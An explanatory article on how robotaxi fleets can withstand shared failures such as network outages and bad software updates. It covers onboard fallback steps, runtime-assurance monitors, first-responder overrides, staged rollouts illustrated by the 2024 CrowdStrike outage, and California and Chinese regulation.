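A city's robotaxis could run on four different controllers and still all stop if every car had to wait for an answer from the same remote office. One remedy is to let the cars act without the answer, and another is to give people on the street some control over them.

Some decisions have to be local, such as braking for a pedestrian, because an answer from a server would come too late. A robotaxi can also decide locally how to cross a junction with dead signals, drive round a parked lorry or find a place to pull over, since most of what matters is within range of its sensors. But those sensors can't detect that a bridge is closed two miles ahead, or that 50 other cars are heading for the same street.

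### What a car needs to act alone

To decide locally, a car needs its own sensors, an onboard computer to interpret them, a stored map, a fallback plan and permission to act without a remote response. It should also record when its map was last updated, because a week-old map is still reliable for streets but not for roadworks. The fallback plan has to be ready before anything goes wrong. For example, a car on an elevated road should always have the next reachable exit in memory, so that it doesn't have to search for one when the connection drops.

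A vehicle that is able to continue may still stop because it lacks permission. In the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars that were able to cross a dark junction still waited for a person to confirm. Official limits can have a similar effect. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) discusses driverless trucks that police divert from a freeway. The detour may be outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the truck for, so the truck may have to make a fallback stop even if the road ahead is clear.

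### The fallback ladder

A car that has lost its connection has several options between driving on normally and stopping dead. They form a ladder, and the car should use the highest step it can still manage safely:

| Step | What the car needs without a network | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits | Working sensors and planning, a recent map, stored limits on speed, area and time | The car can't learn of new closures |
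| Leave the main traffic | A stored exit or side street within reach, and the ability to change lanes | The exit may be closed or jammed |
| Park | The ability to recognise a free, legal space | Many cars may need the same spaces |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and hazard lights | The car blocks traffic until someone moves it |

How a car should respond to a fault depends on what has failed. A lost connection leaves the sensors and brakes intact, so the car could finish its trip at a lower speed and then park. A car whose cameras have failed may have to stop where it is because it can't change lanes safely. If an operator programs cars to stop immediately for both faults, a network failure will leave many cars blocking streets when they could have driven away.

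Parking gets harder when a whole fleet does it at once. If 300 cars lose their connection in a district with 200 free spaces, 100 of them can't park and may circle the same streets. The operator could reduce the crowding by storing a different list of parking places in each car, or by adding a random delay, as inverters do when they restart.

Seven companies described their remote assistance to Senator Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck must stay safe whenever a remote assistant doesn't respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Zoox claimed that their cars can drive without a connection and pull over by themselves. Motional promised a controlled stop suited to the road, and Nuro promised only a "safe state", which could mean almost any step on the ladder. May Mobility treated its fallback planning as confidential, and Tesla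 did not describe what its cars do when the connection fails.

The letters contain no test results for lost connections, and they describe what one vehicle would do. A more convincing test would cut the connection to every car in a district at once and count how many reached each step.

### When to ask and when to act

A car with a working connection still has to choose between acting alone and waiting for a person. If a check would remove the error, the car should act alone when

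chance of error × cost of the error < waiting time × cost of waiting per minute

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car crossing a dark junction alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that costs 10,000 units, and that each minute of waiting costs 1 unit. The expected cost of the error is 1 unit, so the check is worth a wait of up to one minute. If the chance of error changes, so does the longest worthwhile wait:

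| Chance of error | Longest wait worth accepting | If answers take 30 seconds | If answers take 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 seconds | Act | Act |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 minute | Ask | Act |
| 1 in 500 | 20 minutes | Ask | Ask |

The middle row shows why a fixed rule can go wrong. An engineer who expected answers within 30 seconds would sensibly program the car to ask. If a surge then stretched the wait to ten minutes, the car would lose 10 units by waiting to avoid an expected loss of 1. But a blackout can also make the junction more dangerous, with pedestrians in the dark and drivers who ignore the four-way rule. If the chance of error rose to 1 in 500, asking would still be the better choice, even with the longer wait.

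Small error rates also add up across a fleet. If Waymo's cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals in the blackout unaided, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 crossings would have meant 0.7 errors on average, while a rate of 1 in 500 would have meant 14.

The car can often reduce the loss from waiting by moving out of traffic first. If waiting in a parking space loses 0.1 units a minute instead of 1, the check in the middle row is worth a ten-minute wait. For a risky decision during a surge, the best choice may therefore be to leave the traffic and then request the check.

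Human checks are also imperfect, because assistants can miss errors or introduce new ones. If they catch only 80% of errors, the same check is worth 0.8 units, or 48 seconds in traffic.

To apply the rule, a car needs an estimate of the wait, which the operator's servers could send with each acknowledgement. If no acknowledgement arrives, the car knows only how long it has already waited. It can't recover that time, so only the remaining wait counts. But a long wait without a reply is a sign that the queue is long or the connection has failed, and both are reasons to stop waiting.

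Some requests for help need not delay the car. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its software may ask for help even if it could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers. Better software can also remove the need to ask. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, though these shares don't measure how far the total fell.

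Zoox also manages demand centrally. It monitors how busy its assistants are and can put fewer robotaxis into service, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Having fewer cars on the road reduces requests, but only if the company acts before the surge has stopped the cars.

### A simple controller in reserve

Cars that act alone depend more on driving software that is too complex for anyone to verify completely. Runtime assurance limits the risk from faults in that software by keeping a simpler controller in reserve. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to the simpler one before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not bring it to safety.

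The monitor must switch to the simple controller while the car still has room to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Its simple controller takes 0.2 seconds to respond, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 3 metres before it starts to brake and 22.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch at least 25.5 metres from the lorry. If it waits until the lorry is 20 metres away, the car will hit it at about 27 km/h, even though the simple controller works as designed.

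Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, which can be small. They can then replace or retrain the complex controller without repeating all of that work.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters is a working example. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 in Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness. The pilot takes the place of the complex controller here, but the switch works the same way.

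The fighter's problem is simpler than a robotaxi's because mountains don't move and climbing away from them is nearly always safe. A robotaxi's simple controller can brake or steer to the shoulder, but if there is no shoulder, the car ends up on the lowest step of the ladder.

A monitor also checks only for the dangers its designers have defined. Waymo told Markey about a related safeguard, software designed to refuse unsafe paths from remote assistants. In Austin, however, the remote assistant gave the car wrong information about the school bus. A collision check would not catch such an error if the road past the bus was clear.

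A monitor copied to every machine is itself shared. If it mistakes steam from a manhole for a solid object, each car that passes will brake, and if it can't detect a certain kind of trailer, none of the cars' monitors will protect against it. The monitor can be especially weak if it uses the same recognition model as the complex controller, because one misread image may cause both to fail. A separate sensor and a simpler way of measuring distance would help, though all the monitors would still share any flaw in that method. An operator has to test for false alarms as carefully as for missed dangers, since a false alarm can stop many cars that were driving correctly.

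### Robot swarms without a central controller

Robot swarms leave more decisions to the individual machine than any robotaxi fleet does. Each robot reacts only to what it senses nearby, and no central computer controls the swarm. Researchers often assumed that this made swarms robust, but Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* (2006) that few had supported the claim with analysis or experiments.

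*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) describes a test with ten small wheeled robots that had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot steered away from close neighbours. After 2.5 seconds without needing to do so, it turned towards the estimated centre of the group. Robots that could detect the beacon kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots for which others blocked the beacon, and this difference moved the group towards it. No robot could sense the beacon's direction on its own, and the method needed at least five robots.

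The researchers then made some robots fail, and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind. They ran each case ten times:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failure did not slow the group | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
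| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds, with success in only 6 of 10 runs |

A dead robot was only an obstacle, but one that could still signal and couldn't move held up the others because its neighbours kept turning back towards it. In the six runs that succeeded with two such robots, up to three healthy ones stayed behind with them. Times varied considerably between runs, so the small difference between the baseline and one dead robot may be due to chance, but the effect of a partial failure is much too large to be explained that way.

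Because the robots were controlled locally, they had no central computer that could break. But they all followed the same rule, which treated a stuck neighbour like a healthy one.

Adding robots doesn't solve the problem, because a larger swarm is wider, so it has further to go to leave a failed robot behind, and it moves more slowly. Its width grows with the square root of the number of robots and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it needs grows in proportion to the number of robots. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated from the trials that it takes about 88 seconds per robot.

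A swarm of 40 would therefore need almost an hour. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, between four and five of the 40 would fail during that hour. In the model, a swarm can cope with at most 10% of its robots failing, or four robots here, so its chance of success is about 50%. If the robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, the largest swarm with 90% reliability would have 70 robots instead of 20.

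These figures for larger swarms come from the model, since the trials never used more than ten robots. The 10% limit is also an estimate. The model treats the robots' failures as independent, and a copied software flaw that stopped several motors at once would be worse.

Later researchers have tried to make swarms deal with faults actively. Millard (2016) developed a way for robots to detect faults in one another. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that trying to resolve gradual faults before they hinder the swarm worked as well as or better than reacting to failures in almost all the cases tested. Such methods suit worn motors and other faults that make one robot behave differently from the rest. They would be less useful against a flaw copied to every robot if each robot judged its neighbours by what its own software would do, because the wrong behaviour would look normal.

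### What people at the scene can do

A person in the street can often see at once what a car has misunderstood. Passengers have the least power to intervene. They can usually open the doors, press a help button and call the company, but opening the doors helps little in the middle of a fast road, as passengers in Wuhan found. Few companies would let a passenger drive, since the passenger might be a child or drunk.

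Police and firefighters can move a stopped car themselves. In March 2026, a stopped Waymo car briefly blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The emergency medical service told Axios that the officer followed the established procedure and moved the car quickly, with no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

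TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six emergencies in which first responders had to move Waymo cars out of traffic. When the highway patrol turned drivers around during a fire near Redwood City, California, a Waymo car could not turn around. A company employee asked the officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. The manual controls worked in such cases, but using them took officers away from the emergency. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as Austin and San Francisco are effectively subsidising the companies.

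Officers also have to know how to deal with the cars. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person. In San Antonio, police and fire crews have quick-reference guides on contacting the company, handling an unresponsive car and redirecting cars away from an incident, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). But police in four cities told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that vehicles and procedures differed from company to company, a difficulty that would not arise with uniform fleets.

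California now requires some of these powers. Companies must give first responders access to manual override systems and answer their calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that each company's plan must include instructions for crews on removing a vehicle from the road.

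Local emergency officials can also electronically close an area to driverless vehicles. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* specifies that the deadline applies to issuing this direction, so cars in a traffic jam may take much longer to get out. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

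An electronic closure can keep hundreds of cars away from a fire scene with one message, while an officer can move only one car at a time. But the message travels through the company's servers, so it may not reach cars that have lost their connection. As a backup, people at the scene can drive those cars manually if they have a steering wheel. A car without manual controls may need a remote driver to move it, which also requires a connection.

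Ideally, officers would have to intervene less often. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare exceptions and called on developers to fix the problem immediately.

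### Who else could use the controls

A control that works for any police officer may also work for a thief dressed as one. If a whole fleet shared one override code, anyone who learned it could use it on every car, as with the built-in keys in Unitree's robots. A fresh code for each car and incident would be safer, but the officer might need a connection to get it. A false closure message could do wider damage by emptying a district of robotaxis or sending them all into neighbouring streets.

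Limiting what the controls can do would reduce the harm. According to its letter, Tesla lets staff take direct control of a car remotely only when it is stationary or nearly so, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but had never used it outside training. A similar speed limit on manual override would make it hard for a thief to take a car far, but an officer could still clear a lane, since a car at 10 mph covers 100 metres in about 22 seconds.

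A company that can redirect a car or hold it in place also has some power over its passengers. In San Mateo, California, a Waymo car in effect delivered two young passengers to the police, according to Mehta, an attorney who writes for the legal website FindLaw. Passengers should therefore be able to open the doors from the inside even when someone else controls the car.

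## Limiting how far a fault can spread

Some shared faults will get past every test, but an operator can still limit in advance how many machines any one fault can reach. Watertight compartments do the same for a ship by keeping one hole from flooding the whole hull.

### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged rollout, the operator installs new software on a few machines before the rest. With a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, it might start with 50 test cars, spread over several cities to cover varied conditions. It watches them for a fixed period and compares them with cars that still run the old version on the same streets. Before the release, engineers write a stop rule, such as "end the trial if any car enters a closed lane". If that happens, the operator returns the test cars to the old version, which each car should keep on board. If not, it updates 500 cars, watches again, and then updates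 the others.

The chance that a trial reveals a defect depends on how many hours the machines run. If a defect causes failures at random at a rate of r per machine-hour, and k machines run for T hours, the expected number of failures is rkT and

chance of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−rkT)

For a defect that causes one failure in 10,000 machine-hours, and cars that run around the clock, the formula gives:

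| Trial | Machine-hours | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cars for one day | 1,200 | 11% |
| 50 cars for three days | 3,600 | 30% |
| 500 cars for one day | 12,000 | 70% |
| 500 cars for three days | 36,000 | 97% |

Updating all 4,000 cars at once would produce the first failure sooner, after two and a half hours on average, but one failure seldom reveals its cause. If engineers need ten more days to recognise the pattern and reverse the update, 50 updated cars will have about one more failure in that time, and 4,000 will have about 96.

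The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure. An operator learns of a collision almost immediately, but may not learn that a car drove past a school bus until a citation arrives. If staff notice only half the failures, the 97% in the last row falls to 83%.

It also assumes that failures can happen at any time. A defect that appears only in a citywide blackout stays hidden in all four trials. If a city has such a blackout once in five years, the chance of one during a three-day trial is about 0.16%, and adding cars in the same city doesn't raise it.

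Stop rules are harder to write for events that also happen with good software, such as hard braking. Suppose cars normally brake hard once in 1,000 hours, and the new version triples that rate. A rule that ends the one-day, 50-car trial at five events would stop a good release less than 1% of the time, but it would catch the bad one only 29% of the time. If the trial ran for three days and ended at nine events, it would catch the bad release 75% of the time and stop a good one about 1% of the time. Lengthening the trial therefore helps more than lowering the limit, which would mostly produce false alarms.

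Staging also slows repairs. If the *old* version has the defect in the table, a four-day rollout allows about 35 more failures in the cars still waiting. An operator can avoid many of these failures by first keeping its cars away from the dangerous situation, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads, and then releasing the repair in stages.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known failure of an update sent to everyone at once involved office computers. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update crippled millions of Windows devices around the world, according to The Hacker News (2024). The devices belonged to many organisations, but they all took their updates from CrowdStrike.

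The crash came from a mistake made months earlier, when CrowdStrike added a new template for rules that detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template had 21 input fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. The company tested the template before its first use in March, and three more updates based on it worked normally in April.

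On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more updates. A bug in the program that checks updates let one of them through with bad data. When Falcon loaded that update, it tried to read memory beyond the values it had received, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, reposted by Publicnow (2024), the company put the update straight into service because of the tests in March, its trust in the checking program and the success of the earlier updates.

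That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the earlier updates probably never needed the missing 21st value and could have run for years without exposing the mismatch. A small test group would almost certainly have revealed the fault in the July update. Even if only one computer in ten had crashed in the first hour, a group of 50 would have had a 99.5% chance of at least one crash.

About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Many had recovered within hours. A computer that crashes every time it starts can't download a correction, so restoring the old version is dependable only if the machine can do it without help. The same applies to a robotaxi whose new software won't start.

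CrowdStrike then began sending updates of this type to successive groups of computers before general release, and gave customers more control over when they receive them, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). It also began checking the number of input fields and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its data. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) reports that the company hired two outside firms for further reviews. The field check prevents a repeat of this particular mistake, but staged release would also limit the harm from unforeseen ones.

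CrowdStrike had a reason to move quickly, because such updates help Falcon recognise new attacks and a computer that waits for one is less protected. Robotaxi companies face the same choice between speed and testing when they repair a security flaw. For urgent repairs, an operator could shorten the trial to an hour or two, which would still catch an update that crashes its machines.

### Separate server groups

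A server can also fail when nobody has updated anything. To limit the damage, an operator can divide the shared backend into groups, each with its own servers, databases and network connections, and assign each car to one group. If 1,200 cars are split evenly among six groups, the loss of one group affects 200 cars.

Separating the cars into groups contains a fault only if the groups share no essential part. If all six groups use one login service, its failure disconnects all 1,200 cars. The operator also has to update the groups one at a time, because a wrong map sent to all six at once would reach every car.

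Splitting a fleet into separate groups requires more idle capacity. Suppose one server can handle 100 cars and every group needs a spare. A single backend for 1,200 cars needs 12 servers and one spare, or 13 in all. Six groups of 200 cars need two servers and a spare each, or 18 in all. Repairs also take longer with more groups, and staff can more easily miss one, as DJI did when its first repair left some servers unprotected.

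Moving cars from a failed group to the others can spread the failure. If the 200 cars divide equally among the five remaining groups, each group's load rises by 20%. Any group already using more than about 83% of its capacity would then be overloaded and might fail too. The operator needs to limit how many cars each group will accept, and cars that no group accepts must be able to park without a server.

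### Two versions in service at once

An operator could keep a quarter of the fleet on the previous version for a month after a rollout. If the new version had a defect that took weeks to appear, those cars would not have it. The operator could also compare the two versions fairly, because both groups of cars would drive through the same storms and school terms.

Keeping an old version in service gives far less variety than using independently built controllers, because successive versions share most of their code. Waymo's flood recall, for example, covered two whole generations of its driving system. An old version helps mainly against defects that the latest update introduced, such as Waymo's school-bus flaw.

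An operator that runs two versions of the driving software, two of the server software and two map formats has to test eight combinations instead of one. Engineers may have to write and test an urgent repair twice, and cars on the older version keep its known faults for longer.

California restricts keeping two software versions on the road when the cars belong to customers. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must not let a car that someone else owns or leases drive itself until the car has the available safety and map updates. The rule covers only updates that the manufacturer has "fully validated and released", so the manufacturer can still run a trial before release. The rule does not cover cars the manufacturer owns, so a company such as Waymo can run two versions in its own fleet.

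### Fewer machines in one area

An operator or a city can also limit how many cars work in one area. A sensible limit depends on how quickly crews can remove stopped cars. Ten crews that each need 20 minutes per car can clear 30 cars an hour, so a city that wants every stranded car off the road within an hour can accept at most 30 stranded at once. If nine out of ten cars can park themselves after a failure, the limit for the area rises from 30 to 300. A company with better on-board fallback could therefore safely run a larger fleet.

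A permanent limit on the number of cars in service leaves passengers waiting on busy evenings and cars idle in the depot. A temporary limit reduces both problems, but operators would need it most when demand is highest, such as after San Francisco's fireworks.

California's DMV can impose such limits as a penalty or a precaution. Article 3.8 allows it to reduce a company's daily fleet in an area, its hours or the roads it may use. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the restriction can take effect immediately. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it corrected the problem.

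The same rules let the DMV immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving software. If a company uses several controllers, a suspension might cover only a fraction of its cars, but Waymo's recalls usually list every car with the affected software, which can be the whole driverless fleet.

### Testing the whole fleet

A test of one car can show that it finds a parking space when its connection fails. It can't show what happens when 300 cars look for spaces in the same district. For that, an operator has to test the cars, servers, assistants and road crews together:

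| Test | What the operator does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Disconnects every car in one district at the same moment | How many cars park and how many stop in a lane |
| Blackout | Replays a real power cut in simulation with the full fleet | Requests per minute and the longest wait for an answer |
| Earthquake | Combines blocked roads, dead signals, a failing network and closures by officials | How soon the cars clear the routes that ambulances need |
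| Surge of requests | Sends assistants recorded scenes at six times the usual rate | When the queue starts to grow, and how many answers are wrong |

These tests can reveal the defects that a staged rollout misses, because the operator doesn't have to wait for a blackout. The operator could run every new version through a recording of the 20 December 2025 blackout before any car received it.

Simulation is the cheapest method, but it includes only what engineers put into it. A simulated blackout in which every assistant answered within 30 seconds would not have shown the jam in San Francisco. Live drills are more convincing but more expensive. An operator could begin by disconnecting 20 empty cars at three in the morning, with crews standing by, and move to larger groups as the results improved. Each drill takes cars out of service, and a failed one could block real streets.

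Most of this testing is up to the companies. To get a deployment permit in California, a manufacturer must certify that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe. It must also describe what the cars do if their communication link fails, and how staff deal with cars that have made a fallback stop. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case, but Article 3.8's application requirements do not include a test that disconnects a whole fleet. The required 50,000 test miles don't ensure that a company runs such a test, since it could drive all of them with a few cars on ordinary days.

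Few test results are public. None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey gave results from a test of lost connections. The most informative evidence so far comes from real failures. California now collects reports of immobilised cars, which should at least let the DMV count how often many cars stop together.

### China's permit freeze

In April 2026, Chinese regulators responded to the Wuhan stoppage by suspending new licences for cars that drive without human help. Bloomberg's report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The suspension prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting test projects or expanding to new cities. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from the cities concerned and told local governments to review their own programmes and improve safety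 monitoring.

Baidu's cars in Wuhan were already off the road, but Pony AI and WeRide, another robotaxi company, said their services elsewhere in China were running normally. The freeze therefore stopped the number of cars that could fail together from growing, but did not reduce it. It also penalised companies that had no part in the stoppage.

The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times. One of the first went to Momenta, a driving-software company, for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, as China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports. Companies regard this type of licence as the last major test before full commercial approval.

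Regulators are drafting new safety rules for highly automated cars and their AI. But when permits resumed, neither the government nor Baidu had publicly explained the stoppage. Unless regulators told them privately what had gone wrong, other companies could hardly check their own fleets for the same weakness.

### California's rules on remote assistance

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require a company to monitor its link to each driverless car continuously and to use a redundant communications network. The California DMV's testing rules, adopted at the same time and extended to commercial service, also require the company to explain to the DMV how it assigns requests to remote assistants and decides how many assistants to have available.

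The rules do not set a minimum number of assistants or a maximum time that a car can wait for one. The 30-second limit that took effect in July applies to calls from emergency officials, so a company could meet it while 400 of its cars each waited ten minutes for an assistant.

Another provision lets assistants answer only the types of request for which the company has trained and certified them. This should reduce wrong answers, but it makes a surge harder to handle because the company cannot put untrained office staff on the queue during an earthquake. Backup assistants would need to be certified before the emergency.

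The industry has accepted the rules, at least in public. Its trade association said companies now had a "clear, workable path" to test and deploy their vehicles in the state, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies also had a reason to welcome the rules, which opened California to heavy driverless trucks.

### Federal and international rules

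In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA demanded that developers stop their cars from interfering with first responders. It promised to meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and to use its enforcement powers against companies that did not deal with serious safety problems. But the letter set no measurable standard and no deadline for repairs. It also concerned how a car behaves at an emergency scene, which is a different problem from hundreds of cars stopping at once.

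Federal performance standards for driverless cars are at an early stage. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, published with the letter, reports that the agency has begun developing them and drafting its first major safety guidance for driverless car developers since 2017. The agency is also making deployment easier. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) invites comments on how to exempt commercial driverless vehicles from existing standards.

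Remote assistance has no federal standard of its own. In a March letter, Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate it because the companies' policies and the qualifications they require "vary widely".

The closest international rule is UN Regulation No. 156, which dates from 2020 and governs software updates in the countries that apply it. The United States is not one of them. Manufacturers must have a system for managing updates, and a vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an installation fails or stops halfway. This fallback does not protect against an update that installs correctly but makes cars drive into closed lanes. Only trying the update on a few cars first would limit how many cars such a fault affects.

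### Duties that grow with the fleet

After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings proposed extra permit requirements for companies with fleets above a certain size. A company would have to show that it could cope with a large-scale failure before putting more cars on the road. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in a Reuters article carried by the Cyprus Mail.

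Under California's permit rules, a company needs a new approval to drive in a new area, on a new type of road or at different hours, to raise its maximum speed by more than 15 mph, or to add a new model of car. The list in Article 3.8 does not include increasing the number of cars or changing to a new version of the driving software. A company with 1,200 cars in San Francisco could therefore grow to 5,000 without applying again, although the remote support and streets that were adequate for the smaller fleet might not be adequate for the larger one.

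The article gives no threshold. A good one would compare the number of cars that one fault could stop in one area with the number that local crews could remove in an hour. A simple count of cars would work poorly because it ignores how concentrated they are. About 20 Cruise cars were enough to block part of San Francisco's centre in 2022, while 1,000 cars spread across ten cities might never overwhelm any of them. Separate server groups and good on-board fallback would reduce the number of cars that one fault could stop, so companies would have a reason to pay for them.

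Duties that depend on fleet size also have drawbacks. To avoid them, a company just below the threshold might hold back cars that are safer than the human drivers they would replace. Large companies could afford the tests more easily than small ones.

Waymo's answer to the blackout was to adapt its own procedures to its current scale and send an update to the whole fleet.
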